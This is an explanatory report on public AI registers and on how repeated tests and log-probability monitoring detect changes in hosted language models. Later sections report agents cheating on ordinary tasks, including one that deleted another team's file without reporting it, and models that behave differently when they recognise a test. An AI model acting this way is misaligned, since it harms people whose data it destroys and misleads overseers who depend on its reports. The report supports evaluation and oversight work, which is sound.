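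The agency published the 90% figure without giving the model snapshot, the version of the system prompt or the dates of the tests. It credits the rise from 76% to both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models. Between the first prototype and the app trial, it changed nearly everything, including the company that supplied the model. It also taught the chatbot to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The two scores don't show how much of the improvement came from a new model and how much from the agency's own work.

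In May the Government Digital Service added that the chatbot was performing at "the same level" as in the recent pilot. If that is right, any change of model between the trial and the launch had no large effect on overall performance. Repeated measurement should produce statements like this, but this one would be much more useful with a number, a date and a model snapshot. Without them, readers have to trust the agency's judgement of what counts as the same.

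### The history in the developers' files

In the maintenance field, the team says that it does not train the model and that "we constantly monitor for updates or changes that may affect our system performance". There is no reason to doubt this, but the record does not list anything the monitoring has found.

The record also omits the largest known change in the chatbot's history. In October 2025, a government minister told the House of Lords that earlier versions had used OpenAI's models and that the current phase was evaluating Claude (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). The minister said the choice of model depended on performance, security, data protection, cost and government standards. The form has a field for alternatives the public body considered, which is the obvious place to mention the other models, but DSIT mentioned only the ordinary search and navigation on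 GOV.UK.

The agency's software developers keep better notes. *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), dated 14 July, explains why they changed the software that connects the chatbot to Claude. The old software came from AWS and worked with models from many companies, but it did not properly support some of Claude's features. These included caching, which lets the system reuse the unchanged parts of a prompt, and a setting that stops the model from using several tools at once. The developers switched to Anthropic's own software but left the model on AWS's servers.

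This change may not have affected the answers, but it plausibly could have, because the chatbot decides what to do with a question by choosing a tool, and the new connection gives developers more control over how Claude uses tools. An investigator who saw the chatbot start to redirect questions differently in mid-July 2025 would want to read this note, which gives a date, a reason, a decision and a list of expected consequences on one public page. The register has no equivalent, and its readers would have to know that the developers' documentation exists to find the note.

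That documentation is also incomplete. *govuk-chat*, the guide to the application's code, mentions that some configuration files are in a private repository, so an outsider who followed every public change to the code could still miss a change that affected behaviour.

The agency has also built a tool for repeated measurement. *govuk-chat-evaluation* describes how the tool runs a set of questions through the chatbot and compares the results with expected outputs. Each task tests one component, so the team can check how well the chatbot sorts questions separately from how well it answers them. The tool is effectively a test battery, and the team's account, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, lists "measuring every change" among the main lessons. The team also monitors live conversations automatically and flags possible problems for a person to review.

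The public can read how the tool works but cannot repeat the tests, because DSIT has not released the questions and ideal answers. There is a case for keeping some of these private, since developers could otherwise tune a system to a known set, but that is not a reason to withhold the scores.

Even the agency has limited records of past conversations, because it deletes each question, the answer and details of the model's responses after 12 months. This protects privacy, since people may type personal details into a chatbot, but the conversations from the 2025 trial will have expired by about the end of 2026. To check in 2027 whether the chatbot's answers on childcare got worse after the trial, the agency will need saved test results, because most of the original answers will be gone.

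### A name shared by two snapshots

Ask Ops Chatbot is a smaller tool, a prototype that answers civil servants' questions about internal personnel guidance. Departments do not have to register internal helpdesk chatbots of this kind, so its presence in the register is to the government's credit. DSIT's *Ask Ops Chatbot* describes the model as "Claude Sonnet 3.5".

Anthropic gave that name to two snapshots, which an older copy of its *Model deprecations* dates to 20 June 2024 and 22 October 2024. They are different models, so a test of one cannot serve as a baseline for the other. The description alone does not show which snapshot the prototype used, or whether the team switched from the first to the second, because the same wording would fit both. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would retire both that October, so neither could have remained on Anthropic's own API into 2026.

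Visitors can filter the British records by organisation, phase and region, among other things, but not by model or supplier. When AWS retires a snapshot, there is therefore no quick way to list the public services that depended on it.

### Complete fields with outdated answers

Counting completed fields cannot detect any of this. The version field for GOV.UK Chat was complete on 13 October 2026, the last day the snapshot worked, and if nobody edited it, it was still complete two days later, when the snapshot no longer worked. The very high completion rate for British records therefore doesn't show how many of the listed models have been retired.

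A completed field may also have been wrong from the start. Janssen's Leiden University thesis on the Dutch register found that officials had correctly filled in only about 15% of the typed fields. Better instructions or a check before publication could prevent such errors. An outdated answer needs a different remedy, because it was correct when the official wrote it and would have passed such a check.

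Parts of a record also go out of date at different rates. The index of GOV.UK pages changes daily, while Claude Sonnet 4 was available on AWS for almost 17 months, from its launch in May 2025 to its retirement. The description of the chatbot's purpose may stay accurate for years. The record has only one publication date, so readers have to guess which parts are out of date.

The Government Digital Service aimed to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March of that year. In March 2026 it analysed the published records to find out how well they improve public understanding and trust. Its purpose was not to check whether the entries were still true. For hosted models, that check is partly clerical, because an official could compare each exact model identifier with the host's list of retirement dates.

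That check works only for precise entries. The privacy notice for GOV.UK Chat refers only to "Anthropic's Claude models", a description that would remain true however many times the service changed from one Claude snapshot to another. The notice may therefore still be accurate about the model today.

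## How registers are kept and who uses them

Checking a record against the host's retirement dates is simple, but an official needs a reason to do it. If no official does, someone outside government would have to notice that the record and the service no longer match. Researchers have interviewed officials and readers outside government, studied how Dutch public bodies run their registers, and audited two German platforms from outside. None reports a case where a register revealed a change in a system's behaviour. But they were not looking for this, and the one system they examined closely was not a foundation model.

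### Floridi's defence and the Dutch critics

The philosopher Floridi argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020) that registers improve decisions about what to do with AI even if nobody reads them, because "the fact that someone may be watching is sufficient". He was writing less than a month after Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers. He also liked the plan to add more services over time and thought other cities could copy the idea.

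The cities themselves talked more about helping people understand their algorithms. Amsterdam's deputy mayor, Touria Meliani, wanted to create "as much understanding about algorithms as possible", according to Amsterdam Smart City's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch AI registers to detail city systems*. Strategic Finance's *Opening a Window on Government AI* reported that Aik van Eemeren, Amsterdam's head of public technology, promised that the register would eventually include all of the city's algorithms.

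Floridi's argument works best for choices that officials make themselves. A manager who expects questions from journalists may choose a chatbot's model more carefully, or decide against having a chatbot. But when a provider changes a hosted model, nobody at the public body makes a decision, and the provider's engineers have little reason to worry about who reads a municipal register. Floridi also thought openness alone was not enough to create trust, and wanted accountability and citizen feedback with "some real teeth".

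*Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen's reply to Floridi, draws on their doctoral fieldwork in the Netherlands. They cited research showing that watching the powerful is often not enough to hold them to account. They warned of "ethics theater", by analogy with visible security measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. A resident who sees a tidy list of parking and library systems may conclude that somebody has the city's AI under control.

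Amsterdam's register sometimes omitted systems used in the same places as those it described. Its parking record described the municipality's scanning vehicles but not the ones that companies operated. Another record covered a system for monitoring whether crowds kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic, but did not mention the police's facial recognition trials in the same locations.

Cath and Jansen's complaint that registers cover largely uncontentious systems is now somewhat dated. They were writing about eight entries in two cities. On 5 June 2026, the Dutch national Algorithm Register had 1,450 descriptions, nearly half of them categorised as high-risk systems (41) or "impactful" algorithms (653). One describes DIAfragma, which builds a combined picture of low-income households for a poverty reduction department.

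A register doesn't show which systems public bodies have left out. According to Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025), Dutch municipalities often use their most invasive algorithms on people who receive financial assistance, residents of "problem neighborhoods" and teenagers, mostly for law enforcement.

The concern that registers give false reassurance has held up better. A record with an exact model name looks well supervised even if nobody has opened it since publication.

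### Who has a reason to update a record

The broadest evidence on how registers work in practice comes from *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025). Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for Dutch public bodies that publish registers, and others for oversight authorities or watchdog groups that might use them. She found that public bodies disclose information selectively, and that the oversight authorities and watchdog groups did not consider the registers useful.

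Nieuwenhuizen also saw signs of a disciplining effect inside government. According to Peljto and colleagues' summary of this finding, registering a system makes civil servants think about whether it is justified, its legal basis and how they manage its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls this effect potential, which seems right because interviews alone cannot show that officials went on to behave differently. She concluded that registers are currently "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public bodies.

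This is better for the quality of government than for anyone tracking drift. Officials probably get most of the benefit when they first write a record, because they then have to ask whether they should be using the system at all. They learn very little from replacing one model identifier with another a year later, although an outsider may need that correction.

*AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) presents interim findings from case studies at six Dutch public organisations. It divides the work of keeping a register into six steps: an organisation makes an inventory of its algorithms, classifies their risks, documents them internally, reviews what it can publish, publishes it, and maintains the record until the algorithm is retired. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet noted that maintenance gets "different levels of attention".

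The organisations also viewed registers differently. Some used them to govern their algorithms, while others saw them as "just an endpoint". An official who takes the second view would consider the work finished once the record is published. In a separate set of 20 interviews for the same project, one person complained that public bodies want a register but don't provide the means or commitment to maintain it properly. This person said that keeping it up to date takes time, and that it ends up as "a kind of token gesture".

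In *Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers*, van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues (2024) used the six cases to develop a reference process that other organisations could follow. A companion paper, *Realizing the Accountability of Algorithms in the Public Sector* (2024), explains that the researchers recorded the process that each organisation "applies or envisions", so some of the maintenance may have existed only as a plan. Van Vliet and colleagues also expected that Dutch law would soon require publication, which would have given organisations a stronger reason to follow the process. The government has since decided against such a duty for now.

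Existing incentives favour new records. The Dutch interior ministry wants to reach 1,600 published descriptions in 2026, according to NL Digital Government. It also wants better descriptions, but correcting an old one doesn't count towards that target.

Britain shows that an obligation can make a register grow quickly. In May 2025 its register had 59 records, and officials had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months, after the government made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). No equally firm rule applies to updates.

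Coverage in the Netherlands has improved. Peljto and colleagues report that Nieuwenhuizen found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. By June 2026, the Algorithm Register listed about 195 of 342 municipalities as having published records. Amsterdam had 69 records, while many smaller municipalities had only one or two.

These counts give little indication of whether records are kept up to date. In May 2026 the record for DIAfragma still had a last-change date of 10 September 2024. It may have been accurate, since a system can run unchanged for 20 months, but a forgotten record would show the same date.

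### What an unchanged record means

Peljto and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their 2026 audit of two German platforms. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (marketplace of AI opportunities) lists AI systems in public administration, 115 of them active in May 2026. The Plattform Lernende Systeme (learning systems platform) had 1,305 projects and focuses mainly on research and industry. The auditors turned Lorenz's design for a national German register into checklists. Using only what any visitor can see, they marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, unfulfilled or impossible to assess.

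Four of the items cover when officials should make or change an entry. Officials should add a system within two weeks of its launch, get an automatic reminder every four months, update the entry after any substantial change, and make a final update within four weeks of the system's retirement. The auditors could not assess any of these four items on either platform. They also could not tell whether the platforms keep earlier versions of entries, which would make changes traceable.

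The operators may well send reminders, since the auditors marked these items as impossible to assess, not as unfulfilled. But outsiders need to know the rule to interpret an entry. If officials had to confirm every entry every four months, an unchanged model name would be decent evidence that the model was the same. Without such a rule, the model could have changed any number of times under that name. Visitors can send comments about each platform as a whole but cannot attach a correction to an entry, where the next reader would see it.

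Neither German platform exists mainly to inform the public, so the audit may make registers in general look worse than they are.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at one Dutch register. The researchers worked with eight people: four employees of an unnamed municipality, two from a municipal ombudsman's office, and two from civil society organisations. The group studied Avola, a rule engine that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. It contains no language model. In two three-hour workshops, six of the participants received a map of the system, based mainly on its register entry, and marked what was missing or unclear.

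According to the register, the municipality had assessed the risks to data protection and fundamental rights. The civil society staff could not tell when it had done so, or whether the assessments still applied to the version of Avola in use. They also asked what Avola's incident reports contained and what anyone did in response. These questions concern the baseline, the version and the incidents, although the staff who raised them had no interest in foundation models.

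The municipality then let the researchers read the unpublished assessment of fundamental rights. According to the assessment, nobody tracked error metrics for Avola. One answer acknowledged that errors happened but called them "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The supplier may have had better figures. If it did not, a performance field in the register would not have helped, because there was no measurement to publish.

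The ombudsman's staff cared more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system worked. One of them said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". Two people cannot represent ombudsmen in general, but their reaction is consistent with Nieuwenhuizen's larger set of interviews. Even so, De Troya and colleagues are more sympathetic to registers than Cath and Jansen are. They cite Cath and Jansen when they ask critics not to dismiss under-resourced municipalities' efforts as disingenuous.

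### Who would notice

Most residents will never compare two versions of a record. The Open Government Partnership reports that research for the British standard found that members of the public may not look for this information themselves but want specialists to scrutinise it for them. Participants in BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of what would improve public understanding and trust, prioritised information that is easy to find and understand. A dated model identifier does not help most members of the public, but specialists could use it.

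It is unclear whether British records have increased trust. The Government Digital Service has apparently not published the findings of its March 2026 evaluation. That evaluation analysed records, which could show how clearly officials write, but measuring trust requires asking readers. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI website, mentions research into how government teams handle the recording process but gives no results on trust. The government already relies heavily on the records. In February 2026 a minister called the British standard the "primary mechanism" for informing the public about how AI systems use data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

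Specialists sometimes notice a change in a register. Between January and August 2021, while Cath and Jansen were preparing *Dutch Comfort* for publication, two entries disappeared from the homepage of Amsterdam's register. One was the system for monitoring distances in crowds. Its page was still on the website, but they could not find out why the city had removed it from the list. The removal alone did not show whether the city had altered the system, stopped using it or merely tidied the homepage.

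They noticed because they spent months writing about a register with only a few entries. Nobody could follow 1,450 descriptions that closely, but a simple program could compare the archived copies and report each edit to a watchdog.

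## Repeating the same tests to measure a change in behaviour

Comparing archived records can reveal edits, but a hosted model can change without anyone editing its record. To find out whether its answers have changed, someone has to ask it the same questions again. A test battery keeps the prompts and scoring rules fixed, so a difference between two runs must come from the system, chance or whoever applies the rules.

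### Building a battery for a public chatbot

Suppose a tester wants to know whether GOV.UK Chat has started refusing questions it should answer. The tester collects 500 questions that official guidance can answer and decides in advance what counts as a wrongful refusal. "I can't help with that" counts. A request for clarification is harder to classify, but the tester can count it or not, as long as every later run follows the same rule.

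The first run is the baseline and is worth repeating on the same day as a null test, to measure the noise. Kaplan did this for 40 set-ups of two small models. On questions about whether a model would seek resources or access that it didn't need, two runs of the same set-up typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so the hardware and software that serve a model can also add noise.

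The tester then saves the date, the known configuration and the full text of every answer. Invented test questions contain no personal data, so the Government Digital Service could keep these answers well beyond its 12-month limit for users' conversations.

Reruns should happen after every known change, such as a new snapshot or an edited system prompt, and on a schedule to catch silent updates. Cheaper checks can detect that a hosted model has changed without measuring how, and if one detects a change, that would be a good reason to rerun the battery early. Each rerun should be compared with the original baseline as well as the previous run. If wrongful refusals rise by half a percentage point a month, every monthly comparison will look like noise, but the rate will be six points higher after a year.

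The right answer to a repeated test question can change over time. If the government changes a tax threshold, a tester using last year's answer key will mark a correct reply as wrong. A good test battery for a public service therefore includes many questions whose answers rarely change, and it has a dated answer key.

### How many questions are enough

Say that wrongful refusals rise from 4% to 8%. With 500 prompts in each run, that is 20 refusals and then 40. The usual test divides the difference by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

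$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\cdot \frac{2}{n}}}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, *p̄* is their average and *n* is the number of prompts per run. By convention, a *z* above about 2 is statistically significant. For 500 prompts, *z* is 0.04 divided by 0.015, or about 2.7, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred comparisons. For 100 prompts, with 4 refusals and then 8, *z* is only about 1.2, and chance would produce such a gap nearly one time in four.

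Before running any tests, the tester should work out the minimum detectable drift, which Kaplan defines as the smallest change that a test would catch 80% of the time. It is 2.8 times the standard error (the denominator of the formula), or about 4 points for 500 prompts and over 9 for 100. A test with 100 prompts would miss a doubling of wrongful refusals more than half the time. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many prompts.

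The formula treats the two runs as independent, as if each had used fresh questions. When the questions are the same, the tester can also look at which answers flipped. The drift statistic *D* from *RADE* is the share that flipped in either direction. Suppose that 22 of the 500 questions went from an answer to a refusal and 2 went the other way. *D* is 24/500, or 0.048, and the refusal rate has risen by 20/500, or 4 points. For flips, *z* is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

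$$z = \frac{22-2}{\sqrt{22+2}} \approx 4.1$$

This is much stronger evidence than 2.7 from the same number of questions. If 40 had flipped one way and 20 the other, the rise would still be 4 points, but *D* would be 0.12 and *z* only 2.6. Even with pairing, the battery of 100 is too small. At best it would show four flips, all towards refusal, and if flips in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

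*D* does not show the direction of a change. If 30 responses change from answers to refusals and another 30 change from refusals to answers, *D* is 0.12 although the refusal rate is the same. *RADE* treats a value above zero as a reason to inspect the affected requests, since an update may have improved the responses. Accuracy has to be scored separately because *D* does not measure whether the responses are correct.

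The 500 questions must be separate questions, not rewordings of each other. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two topics and had a model word each one six ways, giving 180 prompts per topic. He counted these as 30 in the statistics because answers to rewordings of the same question tend to agree.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A tester who runs the battery weekly and raises an alarm at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three false alarms a year from an unchanged system, and more if the battery has several scores. Repeating the test before announcing a change would remove most of them.

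A finding of no change needs a margin of error too. If GOV.UK Chat wrongly refused 4% of 500 questions in both tests, the true rate could still have risen or fallen by about 2 percentage points.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known comparison of this kind, from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models. Their paper prompted headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In its first version, GPT-4 recognised prime numbers nearly every time in March but 2.4% of the time in June, as Gizmodo reported.

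In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. They reported that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The March version therefore got nearly every answer right and the June version almost none, although neither habit requires any ability to tell primes from composites. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

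*ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model's capability, which is what it can do given the right prompt, and its behaviour, which is how it responds to a particular prompt. Further training can change behaviour without changing capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but saw no evidence that it had lost any capability.

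Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include composite numbers. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, and they attributed part of the decline to the June version's weaker response to prompts asking it to reason step by step. If half of the numbers were prime, a model that guessed or always answered "prime" would score about 50%. The June score therefore fits the critics' account of that version, but the March version must have been doing something better than always answering "prime".

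A change in a public chatbot's behaviour is a problem for users even if the model has lost no ability. Someone asking about a tax deadline relies on the model's response to that question and has no reason to try cleverer prompts. The difference between changed behaviour and lost ability matters more to the deployer, who may be able to correct a change in behaviour by editing the system prompt but cannot restore an ability the model has lost.

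The other results were mixed. By June, GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, but better at questions that required combining several facts. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and its output contained more formatting mistakes, which can stop a program running even if its logic is sound. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou called it "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving.

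The fall in working code was measured between two dated versions of GPT-4, so Chishti and colleagues are not quite right to cite it as drift "without any version change". A customer who knew the model only as GPT-4 could still have experienced it that way.

### Measurements from 2026

A 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kaplan summarises, is closer to the problem of a model changing while its name stays the same. The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two measurements cannot show when this happened, and Kaplan notes that none of the studies of deployed models he reviewed states how small a change it could detect.

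Daily testing gives a better idea of timing. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same political items every day in the weeks before the American midterm elections. Scores differed even from one day to the next. For most of the chatbots, the typical gap for presidential actions was only 0.06 to 0.14 points larger between days 25 apart than between consecutive days. Mistral's gap grew from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. A tester who compared only days 25 apart would have attributed the whole gap to that change, although about two-thirds of it was present between consecutive days.

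The chatbots could search the web, so their scores could also change with the news, much as GOV.UK Chat's answers can change when someone edits a GOV.UK page.

A fixed snapshot does not rule out drift either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's moral judgments in June and August under an unchanged model identifier. One component of the model's bias had halved while a related one had not changed, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The model also reasoned before every answer in the later configuration, compared with 59% of answers in June. Customers have no setting that controls the software serving the model, so the paper recommends recording the date of each test and some reference results along with the identifier.

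A model can look better behaved when it reasons more. In Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, more reasoning shrank a gap of 30 points to about 1. An improvement on a rerun might therefore reflect a change in how often the model reasons, which the tester should record wherever the interface reveals it.

Repeated tests of honesty and flattery in a single public service are harder to find. The closest work tracks releases across the whole market. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) proposes fixed sets of everyday situations that researchers can rerun on every release. These include questions with no right answer and tasks that the model does unattended and must then report on. The method can also be used on a single deployed agent, so it would suit a public body with one chatbot.

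### Differences within one brand

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan opened to the public on 1 December 2026, gives an idea of how much a change of model can matter. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish the results. One of the 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

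| Brand | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Gemini | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Claude | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| GPT | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| GPT | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

A register entry that listed only "Gemini" could refer to a model that cheated in 8% of runs or one that cheated in 63%. Even "Gemini 4" would leave a wide range. The table shows how a service's behaviour could change if its alias moved from one model to another, or if a supplier switched models and nobody updated the record. It does not show drift in any one model, because each was tested only once. A switch could also improve behaviour, as from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

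Small gaps in the table mean little because the test has only 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The rates also apply to agents that can delete files and tamper with a scorer. A chatbot that only summarises web pages has far fewer ways to cheat, so its deployer would need to test for other failures. Gray Swan's battery for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is probably more relevant. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on it.

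Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Deciding whether to accept an update

After measuring a change, the deployer still has to decide what to do about it. Chishti and colleagues propose making most of that decision in advance. The deployer first writes a "production contract", a list of requirements with thresholds. It then sorts its test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would cause and scores each category separately. Finally, a "compatibility gate" compares every score with its threshold, and any violation holds up the update until someone reviews it.

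Their example is an assistant that writes code. It must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, including some mandatory ones, follow the required data format every time and commit no security violations. A contract for a public chatbot might allow at most 5% wrongful refusals and no personal tax advice. The old version in the earlier example would pass with 4% wrongful refusals and the new one would fail with 8%, even if its answers had become more accurate on average.

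A trial of this idea used 25 programming prompts, run by hand on seven Claude models. The code for logging users in stayed stable from one model to the next, but the output for tasks requiring structured data did not. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 wrote in JavaScript when the task called for Python. Either difference could break a program that uses the output, and an average over all 25 prompts could easily hide it. The trial was too small to show how often updates cause such failures.

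Thresholds are the weak point, and Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose theirs by intuition. Requiring a perfect score is a particular problem when outputs are random. A model that gets the format right 99.9% of the time has about a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in 500 tests, so the gate would often stop a very reliable model. But a model with a true failure rate of about 7% could still get a perfect score on 40 tests.

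A gate also works only if the deployer controls when the model changes. The Government Digital Service could test possible successors to Claude Sonnet 4 before adopting one, but it could not keep the old snapshot once AWS had retired it. If the host changes something else while the snapshot stays the same, the new behaviour reaches users before any test can block it. Tests can then only detect the change afterwards, and the deployer can respond by adjusting the prompt, changing the workflow or moving to a fallback.

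### What a stable score can hide

Chen and colleagues' first list of numbers was a narrow set of tests, and a broad set with a single score can be almost as misleading. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven aspects of behaviour in a deliberately damaged model. The overall score did not change, although two aspects had clearly shifted. He then wrote new questions for those two, because results selected for being large tend to shrink when retested. On the new questions, the drop in one of them shrank from about 18 points to 12.

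Separate scores avoid the averaging but need more questions. Kaplan's battery for harmful requests had only 35 questions, so it could reliably detect a change only if it was at least 11 to 23 points. When the model's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79% after training on correct medical advice, Kaplan could not tell whether the drop was real. The style of the questions also matters. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which extra safety training made a model look well behaved in chat tests while it still misbehaved as an agent.

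A language model usually does the scoring, and it makes mistakes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people check every case of successful cheating that its tool flagged, but this could not find the cases the tool had missed.

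Consistent grading errors distort a comparison less than they distort a single score. If the grader misses one in five wrongful refusals, a rise from 4% to 8% will look like a rise from 3.2% to 6.4%, and with 500 prompts *z* falls only from 2.7 to 2.4. A change in the grader is much worse. If it caught half of the wrongful refusals in March and all of them in June, the measured rate would double even if the chatbot had not changed.

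The grader therefore needs a fixed version as much as the chatbot does. Kaplan used an open-weight model, which a tester can download and keep. This grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies. It also added far less noise than the models under test, so money for greater precision is better spent on questions than on a more capable grader. If the grader has to change, the tester can use the new one to rescore the saved answers from every earlier run.

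Scores can rise because a provider tunes its model to published questions or trains on them by accident. An agent with web access might also find the answers. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and found cases of it in tests of programming ability. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, so outsiders cannot repeat its measurements. A public body could publish half of its questions and hold back the other half. If scores rose only on the public half, tuning would be the likely explanation.

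Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated. He had two other models rate how much his own questions looked like tests, and found that the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the rest, though he does not rule out an effect. Other evidence is mixed. In one 2026 study that he cites, reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they did when they did not mention it.

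If a model recognises that it is being tested equally often in every run, comparing its scores over time may still work. But if an update makes the model better at recognising tests, its scores could improve while its treatment of real users stays the same or gets worse. This is less of a problem for public chatbots, since a question like "How do I apply for a UTR?" looks the same whether a tester or a taxpayer types it.

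## Monitoring a model's interface for unannounced changes

A test battery can show how a model's behaviour has changed, but running one several times a day soon gets expensive. DailyBench, which ran a standard benchmark on five language models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that costs about 14 cents a year and needs no access to the model's weights, though it can detect only whether something has changed, not how.

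### One letter, once an hour

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Some hosts also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities, for the most likely tokens. A probability of 61% has a log probability of about −0.5, and smaller probabilities have more negative ones.

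Log probabilities contain more information than the answer itself. If the most likely token's probability falls from 61% to 45%, the model will often give the same answer as before, but the log probability will show the fall.

Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" and ask for one token. The host returns the token and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly between requests even if nobody has changed the model, because the host processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests and may use different hardware each time. The monitor therefore repeats the request, for example once an hour, and averages each token's log probability. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list, since the missing value cannot be higher.

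To compare two periods, the monitor takes the difference between the two averages for each token, ignores the sign, and averages the differences over all *n* tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *ā* is a token's average log probability in the first or second period. Suppose that only three tokens appear on the lists, with these invented averages:

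| Token | Monday | Tuesday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.50 | −0.80 | 0.30 |
| "It" | −1.20 | −0.84 | 0.36 |
| "The" | −2.60 | −2.75 | 0.15 |

*S* is the average of the last column, 0.27. A permutation test checks whether ordinary fluctuation could produce a value this high. The monitor pools Monday's 24 replies with Tuesday's 24, splits them at random into two groups of 24, and recalculates *S*, repeating this 1,000 times. If nothing changed overnight, the real split should give an *S* similar to those from the random splits. If only 3 of the 1,000 random splits give an *S* of 0.27 or more, the p-value is 0.003, which is good evidence of a change.

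To find out how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They trained some versions further, in a few cases for a single step, and deleted weights or added random noise in others. The method's AUC was 0.915, meaning that *S* was larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

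A test with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions reached 0.878, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so the log-probability method's advantage in overall accuracy may be small. But at GPT-4.1's prices, one log-probability request an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking the algebra questions every hour. All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of further training that uses less compute than ordinary training and alters the weights much less.

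### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model offered by one host, so the same model on two hosts counts as two endpoints.

At the usual 5% threshold, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms a year for every unchanged endpoint. The researchers therefore used a much stricter rule, comparing each set of 24 replies with the previous 24 and counting a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An *S* of 1 means that tokens on the list became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely. The change from Monday to Tuesday in the example would not have counted.

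This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two were on Azure and none were on OpenAI's own service. Thirty-four were in open-weight models. Although a downloaded copy of such a model never changes, a host can still store the weights less precisely, update its software or replace the model.

Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains part of the imbalance. The three changes in closed models occurred at xAI and Azure. xAI, Azure and OpenAI together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 0.27 per endpoint-year. The other seven hosts had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or 1.08 per endpoint-year, which is still four times the rate.

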